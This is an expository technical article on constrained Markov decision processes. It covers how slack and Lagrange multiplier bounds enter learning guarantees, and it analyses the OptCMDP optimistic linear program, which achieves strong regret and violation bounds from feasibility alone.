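# Guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes that do not depend on strict feasibility

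## Constrained decision problems, slack and the size of the multiplier

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential decision-making. At each step an agent observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves at random to a new state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the best policy in an ordinary MDP has the highest expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs and limits the expected total of each one. The best policy then has the highest expected total reward among those that stay within the limits. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network controller that maximizes throughput while keeping the average connectivity rate above a target. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard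 treatment for known transition probabilities. Much of the newer theory is about learners that start without knowing these probabilities.

Most of that theory assumes Slater's condition, which holds when some policy is strictly feasible, meaning that it meets every limit with some margin. The slack, $\zeta$, is the largest margin that a single policy can leave under all the limits at once. Performance bounds often contain a factor like $1/\zeta$ and so become useless as the slack shrinks, even though a problem with no slack can be well posed and easy to solve. The factor usually enters through a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty that many algorithms apply to each unit of constraint violation.

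### The problem and its linear program

A finite-horizon problem comes in episodes of $H$ steps from a fixed starting state. Action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ yields a reward $r_h(s,a)$ and costs $c_{i,h}(s,a)$, one for each of $m$ constraints, all between 0 and 1. It leads to state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s'\mid s,a)$. Let $V_r^\pi$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over an episode and $V_{c_i}^\pi$ its expected total $i$-th cost. The problem is

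$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_i}^\pi \le b_i, \quad i=1,\dots,m,$$

and the slack is

$$\zeta = \max_\pi \min_i \,(b_i - V_{c_i}^\pi).$$

The problem is feasible when $\zeta \ge 0$, and Slater's condition is $\zeta > 0$. Discounted problems have no last step, but a factor $\gamma < 1$ shrinks each successive reward and cost, so totals lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The other definitions carry over. Many papers use a constraint that keeps a utility above a threshold instead of a cost below a limit, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

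An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that never randomizes, and one can find it by working backward from the last step. With a constraint both facts can fail, because whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on how much cost the policy runs up in the others. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard way round this. The occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$ of a policy is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in $q$, so the whole problem becomes a linear program (LP):

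$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{h,s,a} r_h(s,a)\,q_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} c_{i,h}(s,a)\,q_h(s,a) \le b_i,$$

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for } h \ge 2,$$

with $q_1$ matching the starting state. The second line is a flow condition: the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. Every $q$ that satisfies these conditions belongs to a policy, and dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by its sum over actions recovers it. In the discounted case a single $q(s,a)$ adds up the visits at all times, each weighted by $\gamma^t$.

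The smallest useful example has one state, one step and two actions. The fast action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is $\zeta$, between 0 and 1. Since the safe action has cost 0, the slack is also $\zeta$. A policy is a probability $p$ of choosing the fast action. Its expected reward and expected cost are both $p$, so the best policy within the limit is $p=\zeta$. This policy randomizes for any $\zeta$ strictly between 0 and 1.

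### The multiplier and its bound

The Lagrangian moves the constraints into the objective at a price $\lambda_i \ge 0$ per unit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(V_{c_i}^\pi - b_i).$$

For fixed $\lambda \ge 0$, maximizing $L(\pi,\lambda)$ over $\pi$ is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$, which standard methods solve. Let $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ be the dual function. It is never below the constrained optimum $V_r^*$, because the maximum includes the optimal policy, whose excess costs are not positive. Strong duality means that the smallest value of $D$ equals $V_r^*$. A vector $\lambda^*$ that attains this value is an optimal multiplier.

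Now let $\bar\pi$ be a policy that leaves slack $\zeta$ under every limit. Strong duality gives

$$V_r^* = D(\lambda^*) \;\ge\; V_r^{\bar\pi} - \sum_i \lambda_i^*\,(V_{c_i}^{\bar\pi} - b_i) \;\ge\; V_r^{\bar\pi} + \zeta \sum_i \lambda_i^*,$$

and therefore

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^* \;\le\; \frac{V_r^* - V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\zeta}.$$

This bound holds in convex optimization generally. *On distributed convex optimization under inequality and equality constraints* (2010) states it for any strictly feasible point, with that point's margin in the denominator, so one can choose the point that gives the smallest ratio. Efroni and colleagues base their dual algorithms on this ratio. Other papers replace the numerator with the largest possible reward. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, use $H/\zeta$, and the discounted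 counterpart is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$.

The replacement can make the bound much too large. In the one-state example $D(\lambda) = \max(0, 1-\lambda) + \lambda\zeta$. For $0<\zeta<1$ this falls until $\lambda = 1$ and rises afterwards, so the only optimal multiplier is 1, however small the slack. The sharp bound is also 1, since the optimal policy earns $\zeta$ and the safe policy earns 0, which gives a ratio of $\zeta/\zeta = 1$. The crude bound is $1/\zeta$, which at $\zeta = 0.01$ is a hundred times larger. At $\zeta=0$ the dual function is flat from 1 onward, so the smallest optimal multiplier is still 1, but every $\lambda \ge 1$ is optimal and the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded.

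The exchange rate between reward and cost sets the size of the multiplier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of $\lambda^*$ as a shadow price, the rate at which the optimum would improve if one relaxed the constraint. If we add a third action to the example, with reward 1 and a small cost $\kappa$, the best policy takes it with probability $\zeta/\kappa$ while $\zeta < \kappa$. Raising the limit then increases the reward at rate $1/\kappa$, which is the smallest optimal multiplier. With $\kappa = 0.001$, it is 1,000. If the slack were above $\kappa$, the third action would fit under the limit by itself and the multiplier would drop to 0. Slack therefore puts an upper bound on how steep the trade-off at the limit can be, but does not determine how steep it is.

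### Duality needs feasibility, boundedness needs slack

Papers commonly use Slater's condition to justify both strong duality and a finite bound on the optimal multiplier, as *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) does when discussing its assumptions. The condition does imply both, but for a finite CMDP only the bound requires it.

In general convex optimization, Slater's condition guarantees that an optimal multiplier exists and that the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. *Descent With Approximate Multipliers is Enough* (2015) states the boundedness result. Without Slater's condition, there may be no optimal multiplier even when there is no duality gap. For example, when minimizing $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$, the only feasible point is 0, and the dual function $-1/(4\lambda)$ approaches the optimal value 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never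 reaches it. This cannot happen in a finite linear program, because the optimal reward is a concave function of the constraint limit made of finitely many straight pieces. Its slope to the right of any feasible limit is therefore finite, and that slope is the smallest optimal multiplier. The largest is the slope to the left. With zero slack, any tighter limit makes the problem infeasible, so there is no finite slope to the left and the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded.

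Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, make this distinction explicit in a setting where duality is hard to establish. They maximize the long-run average reward per step subject to a limit on another long-run average. They assume only that the MDP is weakly communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The occupancy measures of stationary policies (those that use the same rule at every step) need not form a convex set here. A stationary policy may split the system into two closed regions, and an agent that starts in one never reaches the other, so it cannot divide its time between them. The LP over the usual polytope of flow conditions is then a different problem from the CMDP.

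Their proof shows that the difference does not matter. Every corner of the polytope and every point in its relative interior corresponds to some stationary policy; only some other boundary points are missing. With positive slack, interior points come arbitrarily close to the LP's optimum. With zero slack, the feasible points form a face of the polytope, and a linear reward attains its maximum over a face at a corner. For any fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is also linear and has a maximum at a corner, so the dual functions agree. Strong duality and the existence of an optimal multiplier therefore follow from feasibility alone. Yu and colleagues assume Slater's condition separately because their learning algorithm requires the bound $\lambda^* \le 1/\zeta$. They leave open whether duality extends to multichain problems, where some states may be unreachable from others under every policy.

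### How the multiplier enters a learning bound

A learner plays policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ over $K$ episodes. For a single constraint, the weak regret and weak violation are

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^K (V_r^* - V_r^{\pi_k}), \qquad C = \sum_{k=1}^K (V_c^{\pi_k} - b).$$

In both sums, terms of opposite sign can cancel. Strong regret and strong violation replace each term $x$ by its positive part $\max(x,0)$, so an episode far below the limit cannot offset one above it. A bound on a strong sum implies the same bound on the weak sum, but the converse is false.

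A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy at the current price and moving the price. The cleanest version assumes a known model and picks $\pi_k$ to maximize $L(\pi,\lambda_k)$ exactly. It starts from $\lambda_1 = 0$ and sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{[0,U]}\big[\lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_k} - b)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the projection keeps the price between 0 and a cap $U$. If $G$ bounds $|V_c^\pi - b|$, the standard analysis of projected gradient steps, together with the choice of $\pi_k$, gives for every $\lambda$ in $[0,U]$

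$$R + \lambda\, C \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta K G^2}{2}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ bounds the regret. The violation is harder, because a very negative regret could hide a large $C$. Duality closes that escape: no policy beats $V_r^*$ by more than $\lambda^*$ times its excess cost, so $R \ge -\lambda^* C$. Combining this with the case $\lambda = U$ gives

$$(U - \lambda^*)\, C \;\le\; \frac{U^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta K G^2}{2}.$$

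The cap must therefore be clearly larger than an optimal multiplier. Slack gives a safe value for the cap. Yu and colleagues clip their multiplier to $[0, 2/\zeta]$, so their cap is twice their bound on $\lambda^*$. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) also caps the multiplier, outside reinforcement learning, and sets the cap to the multiplier bound plus one.

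The step size $\eta$ determines whether the factor $1/\zeta$ appears mainly in the regret bound or the violation bound. If $\eta$ is proportional to $U/\sqrt K$, the regret bound grows like $U\sqrt K$ and $U$ largely cancels from the violation bound. If $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the violation bound grows like $U\sqrt K$ and $U$ largely cancels from the regret bound. Yu and colleagues use the first kind of step, and their leading regret term, of order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ interactions, carries $1/\zeta$ while the leading violation term does not. The inequality itself does not require slack. In the two-action example, a cap of 2 works for every $\zeta$, including zero. But choosing that cap requires knowing that 2 is enough, and the third action shows that no single cap is enough for all problems.

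When policy updates are approximate, capping the multiplier also keeps the combined value estimates bounded. The primal-dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues projects the multiplier onto a bounded set for this reason, but the set must be large enough to preserve the guarantee on constraint violation.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, show how much turns on the cap. They study discounted problems with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. To reach optimization error $\varepsilon_{\rm opt}$ their primal-dual routine needs

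$$\Big(\frac{2U}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{\rm opt}}\Big)^2 \Big(1 + (U-\lambda^*)^{-2}\Big)$$

iterations. They consider two targets, both with reward within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Under relaxed feasibility the returned policy may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$; under strict feasibility it may not exceed it at all. For the relaxed target they loosen the limit by $3\varepsilon/8$, which creates slack where there may have been none. A cap of order $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ then suffices and $\zeta$ drops out of the bound. The number of iterations rises to order $1/\varepsilon^4$, but the number of simulator samples matches that of an unconstrained MDP. For the strict target they tighten the limit instead, and the iteration count contains $1/\zeta^4$. Two of those powers come from the cap, which is of order $1/\zeta$, and two from an optimization error that has to shrink in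 proportion to $\zeta$.

### Three kinds of dependence, and Triple-Q

A result can depend on the slack $\zeta$ because its proof assumes that $\zeta > 0$, because the algorithm needs the value of $\zeta$ as input, or because $\zeta$ appears in the final bound. Papers that claim less dependence on slack have often removed only one of these dependences.

*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) introduces Triple-Q, which needs no value for $\zeta$. Triple-Q is model-free, meaning that it estimates the values of actions directly, without estimating transition probabilities. It keeps one table of estimates for reward, one for the constrained quantity, and a "virtual queue" $Z$ that accumulates past violation. At each step it takes the action that maximizes the reward estimate plus $Z/K^{0.2}$ times the constraint estimate,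 so the scaled queue acts as the multiplier. The queue changes only once per block of $K^{0.6}$ episodes, which gives the estimates time to settle for each value of the multiplier. Wei and colleagues contrast this with earlier algorithms that take $\zeta$ as an input, including OPDOP, the optimistic primal-dual method from *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020).

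Slack remains in the other two places. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, and its regret bound is of order $H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{0.8}/\zeta$ up to logarithms, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. Triple-Q also tightens the constraint by a margin $\epsilon$ that shrinks like $K^{-0.2}$, and the theorem requires $K$ to exceed a threshold proportional to $1/\zeta^5$. Equivalently, $\epsilon$ must be at most half the slack, so the tightened problem is still strictly feasible. The guarantee of zero violation further requires $K \ge e^{1/\zeta}$, which is more than $10^{43}$ episodes when $\zeta = 0.01$. The user no longer supplies $\zeta$, but cannot tell whether $K$ is large enough for the guarantee without knowing it. Zero violation here refers to the weak sum, so individual episodes can still break the limit.

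Ding and Lavaei give a rare direct comparison of guarantees with and without a known slack, for problems whose rewards, constraints and transitions drift over $M$ episodes. If the user knows a slack $\zeta$ that holds in every episode, regret and violation in the tabular case (a finite table of states and actions) both grow like $M^{2/3}/\zeta$. Their alternative requires only feasibility in every episode and advance knowledge of how much the constraints and transitions drift within each stretch of learning. This removes the factor $1/\zeta$, but the rates in $M$ get worse. They range from $M^{2/3}$ for regret and $M^{5/6}$ for violation to $M^{3/4}$ for both.

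| Result | Assumes $\zeta>0$ | Takes $\zeta$ as input | $\zeta$ in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, dual and primal-dual algorithms | yes | yes, through the ratio of reward gap to slack | yes, through the same ratio |
| Wei and colleagues, Triple-Q | yes | no, but $K$ must be large relative to $1/\zeta$ | $1/\zeta$ in regret |
| Yu and colleagues, average-reward learning | yes | yes | $1/\zeta$ in regret |
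| Ding and Lavaei, known slack | yes | yes | $1/\zeta$ in regret and violation |
| Ding and Lavaei, known drift | no | no | none |
| Vaswani and colleagues, relaxed feasibility | no | no | none |
| Vaswani and colleagues, strict feasibility | yes | no, extra samples can estimate it | $1/\zeta^2$ in samples |

An algorithm can drop the multiplier update and still depend on the slack. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026), a follow-up on average-reward problems, makes the accumulated violation part of the state and penalizes increases in it. The penalty per unit rises with the accumulated total and levels off at a fixed slope. Regret and violation fall to order $\sqrt T$. But the inequality that converts the final penalty into a bound on violation works only for multipliers below that slope, so the slope plays the same role as the cap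 $U$, and the algorithm still takes $\zeta$ as an input.

### What weak sums conceal

When the simple dual method runs for 10,000 episodes on the two-action example, with $\zeta = 0.25$, step size 0.01 and no upper cap on the multiplier, the multiplier starts at 0. While it is below 1, the best response is the fast action, which exceeds the limit by 0.75 and raises the multiplier by 0.0075 per episode. Above 1, the best response is the safe action, which stays 0.25 under the limit and lowers the multiplier by 0.0025 per episode. The first 134 episodes are therefore all fast, and the method then repeats a cycle of one fast episode and three safe ones.

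Over the whole run it acts fast 2,600 times and safely 7,400 times. Weak violation is $2{,}600 \times 0.75 - 7{,}400 \times 0.25 = 100$, nearly all of it from the start-up, and strong violation is $2{,}600 \times 0.75 = 1{,}950$. The optimal reward is 0.25 per episode, or 2,500 in total, and the run's total reward is 2,600, so weak regret is $-100$. Strong regret is $7{,}400 \times 0.25 = 1{,}850$. Each further cycle adds 0.75 to strong violation and nothing to weak violation, so strong violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A smaller step lengthens the start-up but doesn't change that rate.

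The method fails even though its multiplier is nearly correct. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Discrete Optimal Control* (2017) describes how a dual subgradient method with a constant step ends up in a small ball around the optimal multipliers, and in this run the price stays within 0.0075 of the correct value after the start-up. Both actions are equally good at a price of exactly 1, but on either side of 1 the best response is one pure action or the other. The method therefore never plays the optimal policy, which acts fast a quarter of the time. This failure vanishes with zero slack, because no policy can then get below the limit. Nothing cancels the violations, so weak and strong violation under a single constraint are equal.

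Classical primal-dual guarantees deal with the oscillation by having the algorithm return a mixture policy, which draws one of the $K$ policies at random and plays it. In the run, the mixture acts fast with probability 0.26, 0.01 over the limit. The last iterate, the policy in use when the algorithm stops, is either entirely fast or entirely safe. Lu and colleagues observe the same oscillation for a natural policy gradient method on a two-armed constrained bandit. They point out that a mixture requires storing every policy and meets the constraint only on average over the random draw. Guarantees for the last iterate exist, but they often assume coverage, meaning that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Seven of the nine earlier tabular results that Lu and colleagues list rely on this assumption.

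Efroni and colleagues found the same difference between algorithms. They could bound only the weak sums for their dual and primal-dual methods, and they suspected that this limitation was not an artifact of their analysis. They bounded the strong sums for OptCMDP, which solves an optimistic linear program in every episode, has no multiplier and requires only that the CMDP be feasible.

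## OptCMDP: an optimistic linear program solved in every episode

A learner that knew the transition probabilities, rewards and costs could solve the LP for its CMDP once and play the resulting policy forever. OptCMDP, the algorithm for which Efroni and colleagues prove strong bounds from feasibility alone, starts without that knowledge. Before each episode, it finds the CMDPs consistent with the data so far, picks the most favorable one together with the best policy for it, and plays that policy. The episode goes well if the chosen CMDP is accurate, and otherwise produces data that corrects the error. This principle, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, comes from learning in ordinary MDPs, and OptCMDP adapts UCRL2, a 2010 algorithm that uses it.

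### Confidence sets

Let $n$ be the number of earlier episodes in which the learner took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ (or 1 if there were none), and let $\bar p_h(s'\mid s,a)$, $\bar r_h(s,a)$ and $\bar c_{i,h}(s,a)$ be the averages over those visits. A candidate transition model $\tilde p$ must satisfy, for every next state $s'$ separately,

$$|\tilde p_h(s'\mid s,a) - \bar p_h(s'\mid s,a)| \;\le\; \beta^p_h(s,a,s') = 2\sqrt{\frac{\bar p_h(1-\bar p_h)\,L}{n}} + \frac{14L}{3n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{6SAHK}{\delta},$$

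where $\delta$ is the failure probability that the user accepts. This is an empirical Bernstein bound. Its leading term scales with the standard deviation of the observed outcome, so the interval is narrow for next states that rarely occur. For rewards and costs the simpler Hoeffding bound gives a half-width of

$$\beta_h(s,a) = \sqrt{L'/n}, \qquad L' = 2\ln\frac{6SAH(m+1)K}{\delta}.$$

Because occupancy measures are never negative, the most favorable choice is always the top of each reward interval and the bottom of each cost interval, $\tilde r = \bar r + \beta$ and $\tilde c_i = \bar c_i - \beta$. The learner can therefore fix the rewards and costs at these values and search only over policies and transition models.

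### The extended linear program

Choosing them together breaks the LP of the previous section, because the flow condition now multiplies an unknown $\tilde p$ by an unknown $q$. Efroni and colleagues restore linearity by making the product itself the variable. Let $z_h(s,a,s')$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$, taking action $a$ and landing in $s'$. Its sum over $s'$ is the occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$. The extended LP is

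$$\max_{z\ge 0}\; \sum_{h,s,a} \tilde r_h(s,a)\,q_h(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a} \tilde c_{i,h}(s,a)\,q_h(s,a) \le b_i,$$

$$\sum_{a} q_h(s,a) = \sum_{x,a} z_{h-1}(x,a,s) \quad\text{for } h\ge 2,$$

$$(\bar p_h-\beta^p_h)\,q_h(s,a) \;\le\; z_h(s,a,s') \;\le\; (\bar p_h+\beta^p_h)\,q_h(s,a),$$

where $x$ runs over the possible previous states and $z_1$ matches the starting state. The last line keeps the share of visits to $(s,a)$ that lead to $s'$ inside its confidence interval. It is linear in $z$ because $\bar p_h$ and $\beta^p_h$ are known numbers by the time the learner plans.

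As in the ordinary LP, dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by its sum over actions gives the policy $\pi_k$. Dividing $z_h(s,a,s')$ by $q_h(s,a)$ gives the solution's transition model $\tilde p_h(s'\mid s,a)$.

The learner plays $\pi_k$ for one episode, updates its counts and averages, and solves a new program. The model $\tilde p$ is used only for planning and in the proof.

### Why the program stays feasible

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true transition probabilities, rewards and costs lie inside their confidence sets in all $K$ episodes. In that case, any policy that satisfies the true constraints is also feasible for the optimistic program, because it can be paired with the true transition model, and the optimistic costs are no higher than the true ones. The optimal policy is therefore feasible in every episode, so the program has a solution.

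This argument needs only one feasible policy, no matter how little slack that policy has. With zero slack, even the lowest-cost policy sits exactly at a limit, so a program built from the averages $\bar p$ and $\bar c$ would have no solution if they led to a slight overestimate of that policy's cost. OptCMDP in effect loosens each limit by the uncertainty in its estimates, which shrinks as data accumulate. Vaswani and colleagues instead loosen the limit by an amount fixed in advance.

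### From optimism to strong bounds

Write $\tilde V^{\pi_k}$ for the value of $\pi_k$ under the optimistic model of episode $k$ and $V^{\pi_k}$ for its true value. The program could have chosen the optimal policy with the true model, so $\tilde V_r^{\pi_k} \ge V_r^*$. It also enforces $\tilde V_{c_i}^{\pi_k} \le b_i$. With $[x]_+ = \max(x,0)$, these two facts give

$$[V_r^* - V_r^{\pi_k}]_+ \le |\tilde V_r^{\pi_k} - V_r^{\pi_k}|, \qquad [V_{c_i}^{\pi_k} - b_i]_+ \le |V_{c_i}^{\pi_k} - \tilde V_{c_i}^{\pi_k}|.$$

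Each right-hand side compares the same policy in two models, so it is pure estimation error. The inequalities hold in every episode, so a safe episode cannot offset an unsafe one. They also bound regret and violation separately, whereas the primal-dual argument of the previous section bounded the combined quantity $R + \lambda C$ and then needed a multiplier bound to separate the two.

The published proof also includes the claim that the optimistic cost of $\pi_k$ never exceeds its true cost. This can be false, because OptCMDP must use the same transition model for the reward and all the constraints, and a model that leads to high rewards may also lead to high costs. The error is harmless because the rest of the proof bounds absolute differences.

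It remains to add up the errors. A standard identity, the value difference lemma, splits the gap between the two models into one term per step. For a reward or cost function $\ell$ with optimistic version $\tilde\ell$,

$$V_\ell^{\pi} - \tilde V_\ell^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\sum_{h=1}^H \Big[(\ell_h-\tilde\ell_h)(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{s'}(p_h-\tilde p_h)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,\tilde V_{\ell,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\Big],$$

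where the expectation follows the true process and $\tilde V_{\ell,h+1}^{\pi}(s')$ is the optimistic value from step $h+1$ on.

The reward or cost error at the $n$th visit to a state-action pair is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a pair with $M$ visits contributes at most $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt M \le 2\sqrt M$ over the whole run. At each step $h$, $K$ visits are divided among $SA$ pairs. The total is largest when they are divided equally, which gives $2\sqrt{SAK}$. Summing over $H$ steps gives an error of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$.

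The transition error is larger. Later values are at most of order $H$, and each $|p_h-\tilde p_h|$ is of order $\sqrt{p_h/n}$ plus a smaller term. Let $N$ be the largest number of next states that any state-action pair can lead to. Then $\sum_{s'}\sqrt{p_h(s'\mid s,a)} \le \sqrt N$, so the error at a visit is of order $H\sqrt{N/n}$. Summing over visits with the same counting argument gives a total of order $H^2\sqrt{SANK}$.

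The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, strong regret and strong violation are both at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{S N H^4 K} + (\sqrt N + H)H^2SA\Big),$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the episode length and $K$ the number of episodes, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The printed leading term lacks a factor of $\sqrt A$ that the paper's own counting lemma produces. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, restate it as $S\sqrt{AH^4K}$, which has the missing factor and sets $N$ to its largest possible value, $S$.

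This argument does not use the slack $\zeta$. The theorem does not assume $\zeta>0$, the algorithm does not take $\zeta$ as input, and the bound does not contain it. The benchmark is still the true constrained optimum. A steep trade-off between reward and cost does not weaken the bound either. Slightly exceeding the cost limit may then raise the reward far above the benchmark, but strong regret counts only shortfalls in reward.

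In the two-action example, suppose the learner knows everything except the cost of the fast action, which is always 1. After $n$ fast actions, its optimistic estimate of that cost is $1-\beta$ with $\beta = \sqrt{L'/n}$, so the program plays fast with probability $\zeta/(1-\beta)$, or with probability 1 if $\beta \ge 1-\zeta$. This probability is never below the optimal $\zeta$, so regret is zero, and the excess over $\zeta$ shrinks as $\beta$ does. With $\zeta=0.25$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 episodes, and with average counts in place of random ones, OptCMDP plays fast in all of the first 55 episodes and its strong violation comes to about 575. The dual method with a constant step reached 1,950 over the same number of episodes, although it was given the cost from the beginning. Over a million episodes, the totals would be about 6,350 for OptCMDP and 187,600 for the dual method. With zero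 slack and 10,000 episodes, OptCMDP plays fast 31 times and then never again.

### A smaller program with a larger constant

The extended LP has on the order of $S^2AH$ variables and as many constraints. OptCMDP-bonus, from the same paper, cuts both to order $SAH$. It plans with the single empirical model $\bar p$ and moves all the uncertainty into a bonus,

$$\beta_h(s,a) + H\sum_{s'}\beta^p_h(s,a,s'),$$

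which it adds to the reward and subtracts from every cost. The ordinary LP over occupancy measures then suffices. The second part of the bonus is at least as large as any error that a wrong transition probability can cause in a value between 0 and $H$. Every policy therefore looks at least as good as it is, in reward and in each cost, and every truly feasible policy satisfies the program. As in OptCMDP, this needs feasibility and nothing more.

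The leading term of the bound is unchanged, but the fixed term, which does not grow with $K$, rises from $(\sqrt N+H)H^2SA$ to $S^2H^4A(NH+S)$. A media-streaming problem from the experiments of Bura and colleagues illustrates the difference. A device holds up to 20 packets in a buffer and chooses a fast or a slow service at each of 10 steps. It should avoid running empty while using the fast service at most 5 times per episode on average. The problem has 21 states and 2 actions, with at most 3 possible next states for each state and action. The extended LP has 8,820 variables and the smaller one 420. Ignoring hidden constants and logarithms, the fixed term is about 49,000 for OptCMDP and 450 million for OptCMDP-bonus. The $\sqrt K$ term, with the factor of $\sqrt A$ restored, overtakes the fixed term after about 2,000 episodes for OptCMDP and 160 billion for OptCMDP-bonus. These figures compare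 guarantees, and the algorithms' actual behavior may differ much less.

The large constant arises because estimated values can leave their natural range. After bonuses are subtracted, the linear program may assign a policy a total cost far below zero. In an ordinary MDP, backward induction computes the estimates from the last step to the first and can truncate each one at zero. Constrained problems do not allow planning by backward induction, and Efroni and colleagues could not see how to express truncation in terms of occupancy measures. They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can incorporate truncation.

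### The dual algorithms and the meaning of ρ

Even the smaller LP takes a lot of computation when there are many states, so the paper also analyzes two Lagrangian methods. OptDual-CMDP fixes the multipliers at the start of an episode, uses backward induction to find the best policy and the most favorable transition model for the resulting unconstrained problem, and then raises or lowers each multiplier according to the optimistic violation. OptPrimalDual-CMDP evaluates its current policy with bonuses and truncation, shifts probability toward actions with higher estimated values, and adjusts the multipliers within a fixed range, without solving a planning problem.

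Both methods assume a strictly feasible policy $\bar\pi$ and depend on a parameter $\rho$. The paper defines $\rho$ as the multiplier bound from the previous section: the reward gap between the optimal policy and $\bar\pi$, divided by the smallest margin that $\bar\pi$ leaves under any limit. It grows as that margin shrinks, and a reader who takes $\rho$ for the slack itself, its meaning in several later papers, will read the bounds backward. For OptDual-CMDP, leaving out terms that do not grow with $K$, they are

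$$R \le \tilde O\big(\sqrt{SNH^4K} + \rho\sqrt{mH^2K}\big), \qquad C \le \tilde O\big((1+1/\rho)\sqrt{mSNH^4K}\big),$$

where $R$ is weak regret and $C$ is the largest weak violation of any of the $m$ constraints. OptPrimalDual-CMDP has a larger regret term, $(1+m\rho)\sqrt{H^4K}$, in place of $\rho\sqrt{mH^2K}$, and an extra $m\sqrt{H^4K}$ in its violation. Small slack thus hurts the regret bound. The factor $1/\rho$ in the violation bound becomes large in the opposite case, when $\bar\pi$ is nearly optimal and the problem should be easy. It reflects the choice of step size, and a user can avoid it by running the algorithm with a larger value of $\rho$.

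The proof of the violation bound needs a larger $\rho$ in any case, because it requires $\rho \ge 2\sum_i\lambda_i^*$ and the definition guarantees only $\rho \ge \sum_i\lambda_i^*$. In the two-action example with $0<\zeta<1$, both $\rho$ and $\lambda^*$ equal 1. Setting the cap $U$ to $\rho$ then makes the left side of the earlier inequality for $(U-\lambda^*)\,C$ zero, so the inequality gives no bound on $C$. Doubling $\rho$ fixes the proof and changes only constants.

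No choice of $\rho$ turns these weak bounds into strong ones. Efroni and colleagues attribute this limitation to the known convergence guarantees for dual subgradient methods, which would have to improve first. They left open whether Lagrangian methods can achieve strong bounds. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) answered this question for a computationally demanding dual method. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual method, under Slater's condition.

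### Counting the bad episodes

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, use the same extended LP for a different kind of guarantee. They call an episode bad if its policy falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the optimal reward or exceeds some limit by more than $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm UC-CFH has at most

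$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{SAN^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

bad episodes, however long it runs. Guarantees of this type are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The proof again relies on feasibility alone: the true model lies in the confidence set, and the optimistic values are eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. It assumes known rewards and costs, and transition probabilities that are the same at every step.

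Neither this result nor the OptCMDP bound implies the other. If strong violation is at most $B\sqrt K$, then at most $B\sqrt K/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed a limit by more than $\varepsilon$, a bound that grows with $K$. The PAC bound on the number of such episodes stays finite as $K$ grows, but it allows an excess of $\varepsilon$ in every remaining episode, so strong violation could grow like $\varepsilon K$. The PAC bound can also be very large, since its explicit constant is $6\times 2{,}304$, or nearly 14,000, before logarithmic factors.

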